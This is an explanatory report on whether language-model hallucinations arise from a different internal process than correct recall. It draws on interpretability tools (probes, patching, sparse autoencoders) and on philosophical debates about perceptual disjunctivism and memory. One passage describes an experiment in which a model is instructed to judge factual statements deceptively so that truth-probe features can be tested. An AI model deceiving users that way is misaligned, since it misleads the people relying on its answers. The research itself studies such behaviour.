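# Is hallucination in language models a distinct failure mechanism or the same process as correct recall?

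## The question and the tools used to study it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting it piece by piece. They sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as they state facts, and researchers and the press call these falsehoods hallucinations. The word comes from psychology, where it means a sensory experience with no external stimulus. Philosophers of perception have long argued over whether such an experience is the same kind of state as really seeing something, and disjunctivists deny that it is. Similarly, we can ask whether a language model's false answers come from a different internal process than its true ones, or from the same process with a worse result.

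Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put factual questions to LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The model correctly answered Portugal when asked which European country has fado as its national music. When asked about the function of the stard10 protein, it wrongly answered that the protein is a negative regulator of the mTOR pathway and inhibits two complexes, mTORC1 and mTORC2. Stard10 is a lipid transfer protein. The false answer is more detailed than the true one and no less assured. When the questions were repeated, the model answered Portugal every time but described stard10 variously as a regulator of the cell's skeleton, of meiotic recombination and of lipid metabolism. A single answer doesn't reveal this inconsistency. The question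 is whether anything differs inside the model when it produces a false answer rather than a true one.

### Two popular answers

In a December 2023 post reproduced by Willison (2023), Andrej Karpathy, then a developer at OpenAI, wrote of large language models (LLMs) that, in some sense, "hallucination is all LLMs do. They are dream machines." In his account, a prompt starts the dream, the model's hazy recollection of its training documents guides it, and people call the result a hallucination only when it is false. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* adds that he considers this dreaming a strength. He described a language model as 100% dreaming and a search engine as 0%, but granted that errors matter in an assistant built on such a model.

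There are good reasons to think hallucination and correct recall are the same process. A language model uses the same parameters and operations for every word, and its design includes no switch between stating facts and inventing them. Whether a sentence is true depends on the world, which the model cannot check while it writes. Sometimes chance alone determines whether an answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, given the same instructions, sometimes named the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes as KRAS G12D (wrong). The computation behind two such answers is identical up to the first word where they differ, and the difference comes from a random draw.

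Still, "the same process" in this sense covers almost anything a model writes. The model produces French verse and Python code by the same procedure, but something inside it presumably differs between the two.

The rival answer is that models "know what they don't know", meaning that hallucinated and correct outputs arise from distinct internal processes, so internal signals can be used to tell them apart. This is how *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) states the view, which it disputes. Supporters of the view have found such signals in internal activations, attention weights and the probabilities of the output words. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports two kinds of signal. The signal depends mostly on information passing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and comes from patterns in the answer itself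 when it doesn't.

The two answers are partly compatible, because an error could leave a trace without having a process of its own. If the same retrieval process runs for right and wrong answers but yields a weaker result for wrong ones, a detector could pick up that weakness. So a successful detector does not by itself refute Karpathy. Settling the question requires finding out which steps run in each case and whether they do the same thing.

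Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that fitting a model to the statistics of text leads to errors even if every training sentence is true. They argue that errors then persist because most tests reward guessing over answering "I don't know". Their analysis is very general because it does not rely on next-word prediction or any particular network design, but for the same reason it leaves open whether hallucination and correct recall share a mechanism.

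### What counts as a hallucination

In this report, "hallucination" means a fluent false statement that a model presents as fact. Unless stated otherwise, the model produces it from its own parameters, with no source text. The definition is based only on the output, because including the internal cause would assume an answer to the report's question.

True answers also need to be divided into correct recall and correct guesses. In correct recall, the model draws on an association about the subject that it stored during training. In a correct guess, it produces a true answer without such an association. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If a fourth attempt had given the right date, the answer would have been true, but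 comparing hallucinations with lucky guesses like that would reveal little about recall.

Several other kinds of error are also called hallucination. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucination, which conflicts with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the input, as when a summary misreports its document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that this split confuses the source of an error with the standard for judging it, and instead separates errors that contradict the input ("intrinsic") from errors that reflect a gap in knowledge ("extrinsic"). The objection seems fair, but researchers don't use the replacement terms consistently. Kalai and colleagues classify miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as intrinsic, though it looks more like a slip in spelling or reasoning than a misread source. In any case, errors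 about a supplied text reveal little about recall, because the model had the needed information in its input.

Deception and faulty reasoning also fall outside the definition's main use, and Farquhar and colleagues treat both separately too. A model instructed to deceive may hold the right answer internally and output another. A model can also recall facts correctly but reason from them to a false conclusion. Farquhar and colleagues further exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them, such as common misconceptions. These are still hallucinations under the definition above. They are perhaps the hardest case for the view that errors have their own process, since a model could recite a misconception the same way it recites a fact.

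Many writers would prefer a different word from "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that language models have no sensory experiences to go wrong, and propose "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false details that the speaker does not recognise as false. That word suggests that each error is a special event in which something fills a gap in memory. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* argues that people and models are alike only in their observable behaviour, and that the mechanisms differ. Undark's *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's bullshitting* (2023) objects that both medical terms imply a malfunction. "Bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is speech indifferent to its own truth, and Dolan (2024), in *Scholars*, reports that three Glasgow philosophers have argued for applying the term to ChatGPT. It implies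 that a single process produces both true and false output, which fits Karpathy's view. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation as a residual stream: one vector runs up through the stack at each token position, and every layer adds to it instead of replacing it. For one layer,

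new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer,

where the MLP layer takes the sum of the first two terms as its input. The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. The numbers in it are activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, transforms the vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the current position's vector. The name "Barack Obama" at the start of a prompt can affect the prediction at its end only through attention heads.

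MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which Ferrando and colleagues call feed-forward blocks, work on one position at a time. Each multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. One can read this as a memory lookup in which the first matrix holds patterns to match and the second holds the vectors to add when a pattern matches. On this reading, MLP layers are a natural place to search for stored facts.

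After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into next-token probabilities that sum to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same question about sotorasib can get two different answers. For factual questions, the position just before the answer matters most, because the retrieved information must reach the hidden state there for the model to produce the right word. In the recall process, the model enriches its representation of a subject, moves it to that position and extracts an attribute.

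### Probes and interventions

The simplest tool for studying hidden states is the linear probe, a small classifier. To train one, researchers run a model on many questions, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position, and label each state by whether the model's answer was correct. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products, and compares the total with a threshold. If it classifies new examples well, the hidden states contain information about whether the answer was correct, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

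Even if a probe can read information from a model's hidden states, the model may not use that information. Similarly, engine noise reveals roughly how fast a car is going, but muffling the noise does not slow the car. *What do your logits know?* (2026) says that probing measures "information availability in a representation, not causal use". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then test. It also warns that hidden states have so many dimensions that a probe can fit accidental correlations. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, guard against this by training a second probe on random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first probe's success comes from its own flexibility.

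In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another, then lets the remaining computation proceed. Ruscio and Thompson look for a question that a model answers correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. They copy activations at the last position from the successful run into the failing one and check whether the right answer appears. As a control, they repeat the transfer with activations from runs about different facts, since any large disturbance might shift the output. Patching can locate a difference that affects the answer, but it cannot show that the patch repaired the original fault, because the copied activations might be strong enough to override a fault elsewhere in the model.

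Attention blocking prevents one token from drawing information directly from another. Cheang and colleagues give a model prompts such as "Barack Obama studied in the city of", stop the last token from attending to the name across a window of five layers, and compare the next-token probabilities with and without the block. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike. A large divergence means that the prediction depended on information those layers carried from the name to the last token. Because the measure doesn't depend on whether that information was true, the test can sort both correct and incorrect answers by how the model produced them.

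A hidden state mixes many kinds of information, and single numbers in it seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and researchers label it by interpreting the inputs that activate it, which might be the names of famous athletes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists known problems with the method, including duplicate features, features that split or absorb one another, and features that change with the random seed.

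In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that many of the features a truth probe weighted most heavily had little effect on a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to judge factual statements deceptively. They then ranked a dictionary of 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to each. Only 2 features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. On held-out statements, the gap between the shared and probe-only features shrank to 12 percent against 8.5, so the probe-only features did have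 some effect. Nearly all the flips went from True to False, so they did not make the model honest.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden state while the model writes, often a direction taken from a probe or a feature. Some methods push activations along directions thought to represent truthfulness, aiming to make answers more accurate. If the output changes, the direction can influence behaviour, but the model may not rely on it in ordinary use. Strong steering can also ruin the output. Removing features carries the same risk, so Tiwari and colleagues interpreted flipped answers only where the model still produced a valid True or False.

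All these interventions require access to a model's internals, so the evidence comes largely from open models, many of them small. Ruscio and Thompson studied models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and Cheang and colleagues studied two models, with 7 and 8 billion.

Researchers usually score hallucination detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector scores a random hallucination above a random correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC makes methods easy to compare because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it does depend on which answers are paired. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can do well across different questions just by recognising hard ones, and that comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes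 this shortcut. In its tests early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

Support for the internal-trace view can also depend on the choice of baseline. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong detector from output-side information alone. Adding hidden states raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended generation and 0.039 on multiple-choice tasks. A probe that scores well on its own may therefore be detecting mostly information already available from the output.

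## The dispute over perception and hallucination, and what carries over to language models

Suppose someone sees a red apple on a table. Later, when the table is empty, a scientist stimulates the person's brain into exactly the state the apple produced, and the person again seems to see a red apple. The person can't tell the two experiences apart by introspection. Philosophers who accept the common kind claim hold that both are conscious experiences of the same nature, and that seeing differs from hallucinating only in what lies outside the experience, namely the apple and its causal link to the brain. Disjunctivists reject this claim.

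Most of them do so because they are naïve realists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) describes naïve realism as the view that the objects a person perceives are constituents of the experience. When someone sees an apple, the apple itself is part of the experience. A hallucination of an apple involves no actual apple, so on this view it must be a different kind of event, even if the brain activity is the same.

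### Hinton, Snowdon, McDowell and Martin

J.M. Hinton opened the debate in 1967 by analyzing the everyday report "I seem to see a flash of light." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunctivism* explains that he read it as short for an either-or statement: either I see a flash, or I have the illusion of one. Logicians call such a statement a disjunction, hence the name of the view. On this reading, the report can be true whether or not there is a flash, and it need not describe an inner event common to both cases. Critics asked how anyone could mistake one situation for the other if they had no obvious property in common. Hinton replied that they might only seem to have one, since a person can fail to notice a difference without noticing a likeness.

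Paul Snowdon, who developed the view from 1980, found a gap in this argument. Every number that is either 2 or an odd prime is a prime number, so an either-or statement can describe a single kind. Hinton's paraphrase therefore shows at most that ordinary talk doesn't commit us to a common inner event. Snowdon used disjunctivism to challenge H.P. Grice's argument that our concept of seeing requires the object to cause an experience in the viewer. He objected that Grice had assumed the nature of this experience to be independent of anything outside the viewer. His objection requires only that disjunctivism be possible.

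A hallucination of an apple gives a person no good grounds for believing that there is an apple. John McDowell worried that if seeing an apple involves just the same experience, it seems to give no better grounds, which would threaten our knowledge of the world. He answered that an appearance can be either a mere appearance or a fact making itself manifest to someone. The person who sees has better grounds than the person who hallucinates, even though neither can tell from the inside which position they are in. Crispin Wright objected that this does not answer a sceptic who asks why we should think we are ever in the good position. McDowell accepted that he had no proof that we are, but he wanted only to block an argument that knowledge is impossible.

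M.G.F. Martin defends naïve realism from the way experience seems to us on reflection. When we look at an apple, the apple itself seems to be present, not a representation of it. Introspection misleads us only about hallucinations if naïve realism is true, but about every experience if it is false. Martin also argues that his opponents assume too much when they infer that an experience we cannot tell apart from seeing must have the same conscious character as seeing. That inference is safe only if introspection would always reveal when that character was missing. Many philosophers reject his starting point because they think representational theories of experience can explain equally well why objects seem present.

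### How much sameness disjunctivists deny

No disjunctivist denies that seeing and hallucinating have something in common. For example, both are experiences. Martin's version of disjunctivism concerns fundamental kinds. An event's fundamental kind is the most specific answer to "What is it?" that gives what the event essentially is. Martin thinks the answer for seeing an apple is "a perception of an apple", which no hallucination can be, though the two events may still share some broader kind.

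A weaker version of disjunctivism doesn't assume that mental events have fundamental kinds, which not everyone accepts. It claims only that perceptions have some mental feature that hallucinations cannot have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers don't generally count a belief's truth as a mental feature, because it depends on how the world is. A disjunctivist of this sort therefore has to find a difference in the experience and can't just point out that the apple is missing. The philosophers Byrne and Logue reserve the label "metaphysical disjunctivism" for a much stronger claim, that perception and hallucination have no mental element in common.

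Epistemological disjunctivism, which is closest to McDowell's concern, says that perception and hallucination differ in the evidence they provide. This is compatible with their sharing an inner state. Snowdon asked why one basic sort of experience could not have quite different significance for knowledge depending on its context and causes. Similarly, a thermometer reading of 20 degrees is good evidence of the temperature if the sensor is connected and worthless if it isn't.

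### The case for a common kind

Scott Sturgeon argued in 1998 that the default view should be that perception and hallucination share a common kind of mental state, because this explains so much. If a rock seems to be flying at you, you duck, and ducking is rational whether or not the rock is real. In both cases you learn what it is like to see a rock flying at you, and you may be unable to tell which case you are in. The simplest explanation is that the same kind of mental state occurs each time. Disjunctivists, who reject this explanation, can still account for the ducking, because people who can't tell a hallucination from a perception will naturally react as if they were perceiving. They have more trouble explaining how a hallucination could teach someone what seeing is like if it lacks the conscious character of seeing.

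Howard Robinson's causal argument, from the 1980s and 1990s, is more direct. In principle, a scientist could activate the brain processes involved in seeing an apple and cause a hallucination that the person could not tell from seeing one. Philosophers call this a causally matching hallucination. Robinson adds the premise "same proximate cause, same immediate effect", meaning that if the last brain event before the experience is the same, so is the experience. It follows that seeing the apple and hallucinating it involve the same kind of experience. Robinson thought that anyone who denied this would have to suppose that the brain state somehow registers how it came about.

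Disjunctivists usually reject the premise because what a thing is can depend on more than its immediate cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Fred Dretske in which forgers copy the machine that prints real banknotes. Their notes would still be counterfeit, even though they had the same immediate cause as real ones. Similarly, a naïve realist can say that a brain state is not enough for perceiving an apple because the apple itself is also a constituent of the perception.

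Moran points out in *Naïve Realism, Hallucination, and Causation* that this reply is incomplete. If the scientist stimulates the brain while a real apple happens to be on the table, just where the person seems to see one, the person is still hallucinating, even though the brain state is right. Philosophers call this a veridical hallucination. The apple's presence evidently isn't enough for perception, so the naïve realist must also say how the apple and the experience are connected. Moran suggests that perception requires the normal sort of causation. The same issue arises when a language model guesses correctly by luck.

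### The modified causal argument and the screening-off problem

A later version of the causal argument, which Martin and Mark Johnston both discussed in 2004, avoids the disputed premise. It allows that perception may need an outside object and starts from hallucination instead:

1. A causally matching hallucination needs no outside object. The right brain state is sufficient for it.
2. Each perception involves a brain state that could also occur without the object and produce a matching hallucination.
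3. So whenever someone perceives, a brain state occurs that is sufficient for an experience of the hallucinatory kind.
4. So whenever someone perceives, they also have an experience of the hallucinatory kind, whatever else is true of them.

The banknote example does not counter this argument, whose conclusion is that perception and hallucination share an element, even if perception includes something more. A genuine note has something that a forgery lacks, but both are pieces of printed paper.

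This leads to what Martin called the screening-off problem for naïve realists. One property screens off another when it already explains everything the other was supposed to explain. In the hallucination, the shared element is enough to explain why things seem to the person as they do. The same element is present when the person really sees an apple, so it should be enough to explain why things seem that way then, too, which leaves nothing for the apple to explain. If the apple and the shared element each explained the experience in full, every perception would have two complete explanations, which Moran and others find unacceptable.

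Martin responds by accepting a shared element but keeping it as minimal as possible. In his view, the conscious character of a causally matching hallucination consists only in the negative property of being indistinguishable, through introspection, from a certain perception. Perceptions have this property as well, since nothing can be distinguished from itself. Martin then argues that the property can't screen anything off, because its explanatory power derives from that of perception. He compares it to an unattended bag at an airport, which causes an alert whether or not it contains a bomb. Being unattended explains the alert only because unattended bags sometimes contain bombs. Similarly, James shrieks at a hallucinated spider because he can't tell his situation from seeing a spider, and this explains the shriek only because seeing a spider would make him shriek.

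Many philosophers think this account leaves hallucination with too little character of its own. Susanna Siegel's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a hallucinating dog. A dog can't make judgements about its own experiences, so it can't know by introspection that it isn't seeing a tomato. That is true whatever the dog is hallucinating, so it can't be what makes a hallucination one of a tomato. Siegel adds that a state with no conscious character at all could fit the negative description. Martin replies that he means an impersonal indiscriminability, which doesn't depend on what a particular creature can judge. His critics doubt that he can explain this without bringing back a positive character that hallucination shares with perception.

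Hellie, in *The "screening-off" argument for epistemic disjunctivism*, argues that Martin's case for the negative view falsely assumes that a broad mental property with one narrow underlying basis never has another. If so, matching hallucinations could have positive natures of more than one sort. Moran disputes the first step of the modified argument. If a hallucination by its nature requires an abnormal cause, then the brain state alone is not enough for one, and no hallucinatory experience occurs in normal perception. Moran grants that it may seem implausible for a brain state's history to affect what it produces, which was Robinson's original objection.

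Tyler Burge argues from vision science that disjunctivism is false. Perceptual psychologists explain what the visual system does from the stimulation it receives, and Burge thinks they are committed to treating perceptions and misperceptions as the same kind of state when they come from the same stimulation. McDowell has replied that his disjunctivism is compatible with the science. A similar defence is that psychologists classify states in order to explain vision, and two states could be alike for that purpose but differ in what they enable a person to know. This defence seems right for epistemological disjunctivism. It is much weaker as a defence of the view that perceptions and misperceptions have no mental element in common, since the common states that psychologists describe are presumably mental.

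Two middle positions accept that seeing and hallucinating have something in common. Johnston proposes that people who see and people who hallucinate are both aware of a "sensible profile", a complex of qualities and relations such as a red, round shape at a certain distance. Someone who sees is also aware of actual things that have those qualities, whereas nothing in the scene has them when someone hallucinates. Timothy Williamson holds that seeing that there is an apple is a mental state in its own right, which nobody can be in unless there is an apple, and which can't be broken down into an inner appearance plus some outside conditions. But he also holds that its appearing to someone that there is an apple is a single state, common to seeing and hallucinating. Both positions keep much of what attracted people to disjunctivism and avoid the difficulties of Martin's negative account.

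The debate relies on a hallucination that exactly matches a perception, and nobody has produced one. Dolcini, in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*, notes that philosophers stipulate that the two are indistinguishable and don't appeal to actual cases. Patients' hallucinations are often fragmentary or inconsistent, and many patients know the experience isn't real. With a language model, however, an exact match is easy to arrange.

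### What carries over, and four questions to keep apart

Claims about conscious experience do not carry over to language models. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, holds that no experience or other mental state lies behind a model's hallucinations, at least so far. Martin's argument from how things seem and Sturgeon's point about learning what seeing is like both depend on having an experience to reflect on, so neither applies. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, go further and reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshitting" even as metaphors. They argue that a metaphor fails if its two domains are too dissimilar, if no feasible mapping exists between them, or if the domain it draws on is unclear.

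Their objection is to the words, though, and the form of the philosophers' arguments doesn't depend on the words. The arguments need only an internal state, a fact outside it, and the possibility that the same internal state occurs with and without the fact. A language model has internal states, and what it writes can match the facts or fail to. So we can ask four questions about its true and false answers:

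- **Process:** does the model produce them by the same process?
- **Outside reader:** can someone with access to the model's hidden states tell them apart?
- **The model itself:** can the model tell them apart, in the sense that its own behaviour, such as declining to answer, depends on the difference?
- **Relation to the fact:** do they stand in the same relation to the fact they are about?

An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, though people often treat it as if it did. A kitchen scale with a weak battery weighs flour by the same steps as a scale with a fresh one. Someone who measures the voltage can predict which readings will be off, but the scale itself doesn't use that difference. Similarly, a model could hallucinate by the same process it uses for correct recall, and a probe could detect the hallucinations even if the model itself makes no use of the difference.

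If a model's behaviour depends on whether its answer is true, then the difference between true and false answers is somewhere in its activations, and an outside reader with the right tools could in principle find it. But a reader may also find information that the model makes little use of. Tiwari and colleagues found that many of a truth probe's top features barely affected a model's answers. Similarly, if true and false answers always came from different processes, their activations would differ, but activations can also differ when the process is the same.

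Disjunctivism concerns a person's relation to the fact. Naïve realists grant that the brain may be in exactly the same state when a person sees an apple and when the person hallucinates one. They think the experiences differ in kind because one of them includes the apple. Finding identical brain states would therefore not refute them. At most it would support the modified causal argument, which shows that the two experiences share a common element, and most disjunctivists can accept that. Finding different brain states would not prove them right either, because seeing a red apple and seeing a green one involve different brain states, yet everyone counts both as seeing. A defender of the common kind claim could also accept that most actual hallucinations differ from perceptions in the brain.

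One could likewise hold that a language model's answer counts as knowledge, or as a report of a fact, only if it is connected to that fact in the right way. Probes and patching experiments cannot test this view, because they examine only the inside of the model. They can test whether correct recall and hallucination are the same process, whether an outside reader can tell them apart, and whether the model can.

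### An answer that became false

Suppose a developer trains a model while Maria Lopes is mayor of a town, using text that includes many reports about her. On Monday a user asks who the mayor is, and the model correctly answers "Maria Lopes". That evening Daniel Reis succeeds her. On Tuesday another user types exactly the same question and gets the same answer, which is now false.

Only the town has changed between Monday and Tuesday. Nobody has retrained the model, so its weights are the same. Given the same prompt, every activation leading up to the answer is also the same, and greedy decoding must produce the same output. That output was correct recall on Monday but a hallucination on Tuesday.

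All four questions can be settled for this pair of answers. The process is the same, and neither an outside reader nor the model can tell the two answers apart. But the answers relate to the fact differently, since only one matches it. This is the philosophers' causally matching case, but it doesn't depend on hypothetical neuroscience.

If the model's activations *h* are the same on Monday and Tuesday, any detector *d* that takes only *h* as input must give the same score *d*(*h*) on both days, however complicated it is and however much data its designers used. If someone asks the model each of a hundred such questions before and after a handover, the detector gives the true answers and the false answers the same set of scores, so its AUROC is 0.5, with ties counted as half.

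A detector could still help by learning that questions about current office-holders are risky and giving all such answers a low score. But that score reflects the type of question, so Monday's true answer would get it too. To separate the two answers, the detector needs outside information, such as today's date and a record of the handover. Including the date in the prompt will change the activations, but the model still has no information about who took office after its training ended.

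Calling Tuesday's answer outdated and reserving "hallucination" for inventions would build the cause of an error into the definition. The example proves only that at least some false answers come from the same process as correct recall. It doesn't show how many do, and a made-up birthday or an invented protein function could well come about differently.

Screening off looks less worrying in this setting. We need only the model's weights and the prompt to explain why it wrote "Maria Lopes" on Monday, and the same explanation works on Tuesday. The truth of Monday's answer adds nothing to it. But to explain why the weights make her name more likely than any other, we have to mention that she was mayor, since that is why the reports named her. So the computation explains each answer, while facts outside the model help explain why its answers are so often true. Martin's example of the unattended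 bag has a similar structure.

### Memory as a closer parallel

A model answering from its parameters has no present contact with the fact, so memory is a better comparison than sight. In 1966 C.B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed what became the dominant philosophical theory of remembering. Michaelian and Robins summarise it in *Beyond the causal theory?* as requiring a causal connection between the original experience and the later representation, sustained by a memory trace. Describing a past experience correctly is therefore not enough to count as remembering it. If you forget a childhood trip completely and your sister later tells you about it, you can describe the trip but you don't remember it, and philosophers call this relearning.

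The causal theory fits language models quite well. Training text takes the place of the original experience, and an association stored in the weights takes the place of the trace. Correct recall then differs from a correct guess in its cause. Answering from a document in the prompt corresponds to relearning.

Sarah Robins has used the causal theory to classify memory errors by whether the memory is accurate and whether it draws on information retained from the event. The table shows her classification alongside the closest cases in a language model.

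| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Draws on retained information** | Remembering; in a model, correct recall | Misremembering; in a model, a false answer that draws on stored associations with the subject |
| **Does not draw on it** | Relearning; in a model, an answer taken from the prompt, or a correct guess | Confabulation; in a model, a false answer with little basis in stored associations |

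Her example of misremembering comes from an experiment in which people study a list of related words and later "remember" a word that fits the theme but wasn't on the list. They make this mistake because they retained something about the list. In "lost in the mall" experiments, researchers lead people to remember an event that never happened to them, so there was nothing about it to retain. The corresponding division in language models is between associated hallucinations, which depend strongly on stored associations with the subject, and unassociated ones, which depend only weakly on them.

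In *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, Michaelian (2016) objects that one cell of Robins's table combines two different cases. Someone can confabulate and happen to be right, which is neither remembering nor relearning but the memory version of a veridical hallucination. The table has the same flaw when applied to models, because it groups copying an answer from a document with guessing it correctly, and the two have little in common.

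Michaelian's own simulation theory drops the causal condition. In this account, remembering is a form of imagining. The same mental system constructs scenes from the past, the future and pasts that might have happened, using material from many experiences. A person can therefore remember an event without using any information retained from that event. Remembering differs from confabulating because it relies on a reliable process. Misremembering is an inaccurate result of a reliable process, while the result of an unreliable process is confabulation even if it happens to be accurate. To separate relearning from these, Michaelian adds a third condition, whether the process is internal to the person.

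Simulation theory resembles Karpathy's remark that hallucination is all language models do. In both, a single constructive system produces true and false outputs. But Michaelian doesn't conclude that remembering and confabulating are the same. A constructive system can work reliably in some conditions and unreliably in others, which is a real difference in process even if the system never switches to a separate mode for making things up.

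The causal theory and the simulation theory agree about many cases. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, its answers evidently didn't depend on a stored date, and the process that produced them was unreliable. Under both theories, they would belong with confabulation. The theories differ on well-founded guesses. Suppose a model has never seen a particular Portuguese novelist's native language mentioned, and answers "Portuguese" because that is right for nearly all Portuguese novelists. Under the causal theory, this isn't recall, because the model retained nothing about this writer's language, but under the simulation theory it could be the same kind of success as remembering, because the process is internal and reliable. An experimenter who labels every true answer "recalled" in effect adopts the simulation theory, perhaps unintentionally.

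The causal theory is more useful for studying models because it suggests a test. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) argues that people confabulate when what they seem to remember doesn't properly depend on the corresponding past representation. On this view, confabulation is not simply false memory or unjustified memory. Bernecker imagines a hypochondriac who seems to remember having had thyroid cancer, despite little or no evidence, and who really did have it, though it was never detected. The apparent memory is true, but the person would have had it anyway. For a model, we can ask whether it would have given a different answer if the training text had said something else. Researchers can in principle check this by training a model on altered text, but they can't rerun a person's past with different experiences.

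By this test, Tuesday's answer about the mayor isn't a confabulation, because the model would have named someone else if the reports had. Bernecker's theory still wouldn't count the answer as memory, because it requires memories to be true. He notes that stored content can become false when outside circumstances change. So whether a state is a memory can depend on events far from the person's head, much as naïve realists say of perception. People have a partial remedy. Bernecker describes how we keep track of time by changing the tense of our beliefs, so that "she is mayor" becomes "she was mayor then". The model in the example doesn't do this, and gives an old fact in the present tense.

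The parallel is limited because simulation theory concerns memories of events in one's own life, and a question about a mayor is more like a question of general knowledge. Bernecker's discussion of remembering that something is the case fits better. Reading a billion documents in training is also not an experience of the facts they describe. A model can store a false report and reproduce it faithfully, and Bernecker would again deny that this is memory, because the report was false.

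### Do models represent anything that could be true?

Asking how a model's answer relates to a fact assumes that something in the model has content that can be true or false. Philosophers call such content a proposition. It is what a sentence says, such as that Paris is the capital of France. *Language Without Propositions* (Mácha, 2026) argues that current models represent meaning at the level of tokens and lack propositions as bearers of truth. On this view, truth and falsity can't constrain what models generate, which is the main reason they hallucinate. Mácha calls this the "truth representation problem" and separates it from the "truth source problem", which is that training data and prompts don't reliably mark which statements are true.

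Much depends on what counts as representing a proposition. Mácha requires a discrete unit that can combine with others and meets three conditions: it has a definite truth value or probability of truth, engineers can find and change it independently of other units, and training or design links it to a checkable state of affairs or a good substitute for one. The best evidence that models fall short concerns the second condition. Mácha cites work by De Cao and colleagues in which correcting a model's answer about the capital of Namibia to Windhoek also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. If the model stored each fact separately, changing one should not affect the other. Mácha proposes, as a speculative research programme, giving basic propositions their own independent directions in a model's vector space.

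Mácha maintains that models generate all their output from the same statistical mechanism, with no separate belief state that could succeed or fail. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) takes the opposing view that researchers can interpret AI systems as having attitudes such as belief towards propositions, without supposing that the systems are conscious. In the passages that Mácha quotes, Chalmers responds to the objection that AI systems are too unreliable to have beliefs, arguing that people give many wrong answers too and that AI systems are consistently right on many issues. Mácha replies that human mistakes occur against a background of beliefs that people can justify, whereas models' falsehoods are so pervasive that we can't interpret the models as having beliefs.

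Mácha's explanation doesn't show why the model is right about fado and wrong about stard10. If models lack propositions altogether, they also lack them when they answer correctly. This may explain why errors are possible, but to explain why one answer is right and the other wrong, we need something that differs between the two cases. Mácha could reply that answers are correct when statistical patterns happen to match the facts. That would leave open what inside the model matches the facts in those cases, and whether it deserves to be called a representation of them.

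Later in the paper, Mácha also concedes that models do represent atomic propositions, but says that each representation is spread over a vast number of vectors. The objection is then that the representations are tangled together, and it is not obvious that tangled representations can't be true or false. People would probably fail the same test. Our brains are unlikely to store each belief in its own place, and learning one new fact often changes how readily we recall others, but we can still believe that Windhoek is the capital of Namibia. Researchers have also found truth directions in models' hidden states, along which true and false statements separate. Whatever these directions measure, they make it harder to maintain that nothing in a model corresponds to the difference between true and false statements.

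Part of the argument against Chalmers rests on a mistake about how models work. Mácha writes that the middle layers, where Chalmers hopes to find propositions, arise when developers fine-tune and edit a model. But a transformer has its middle layers from the start, and pretraining on text sets their parameters. Facts in those layers therefore need not have been added after pretraining.

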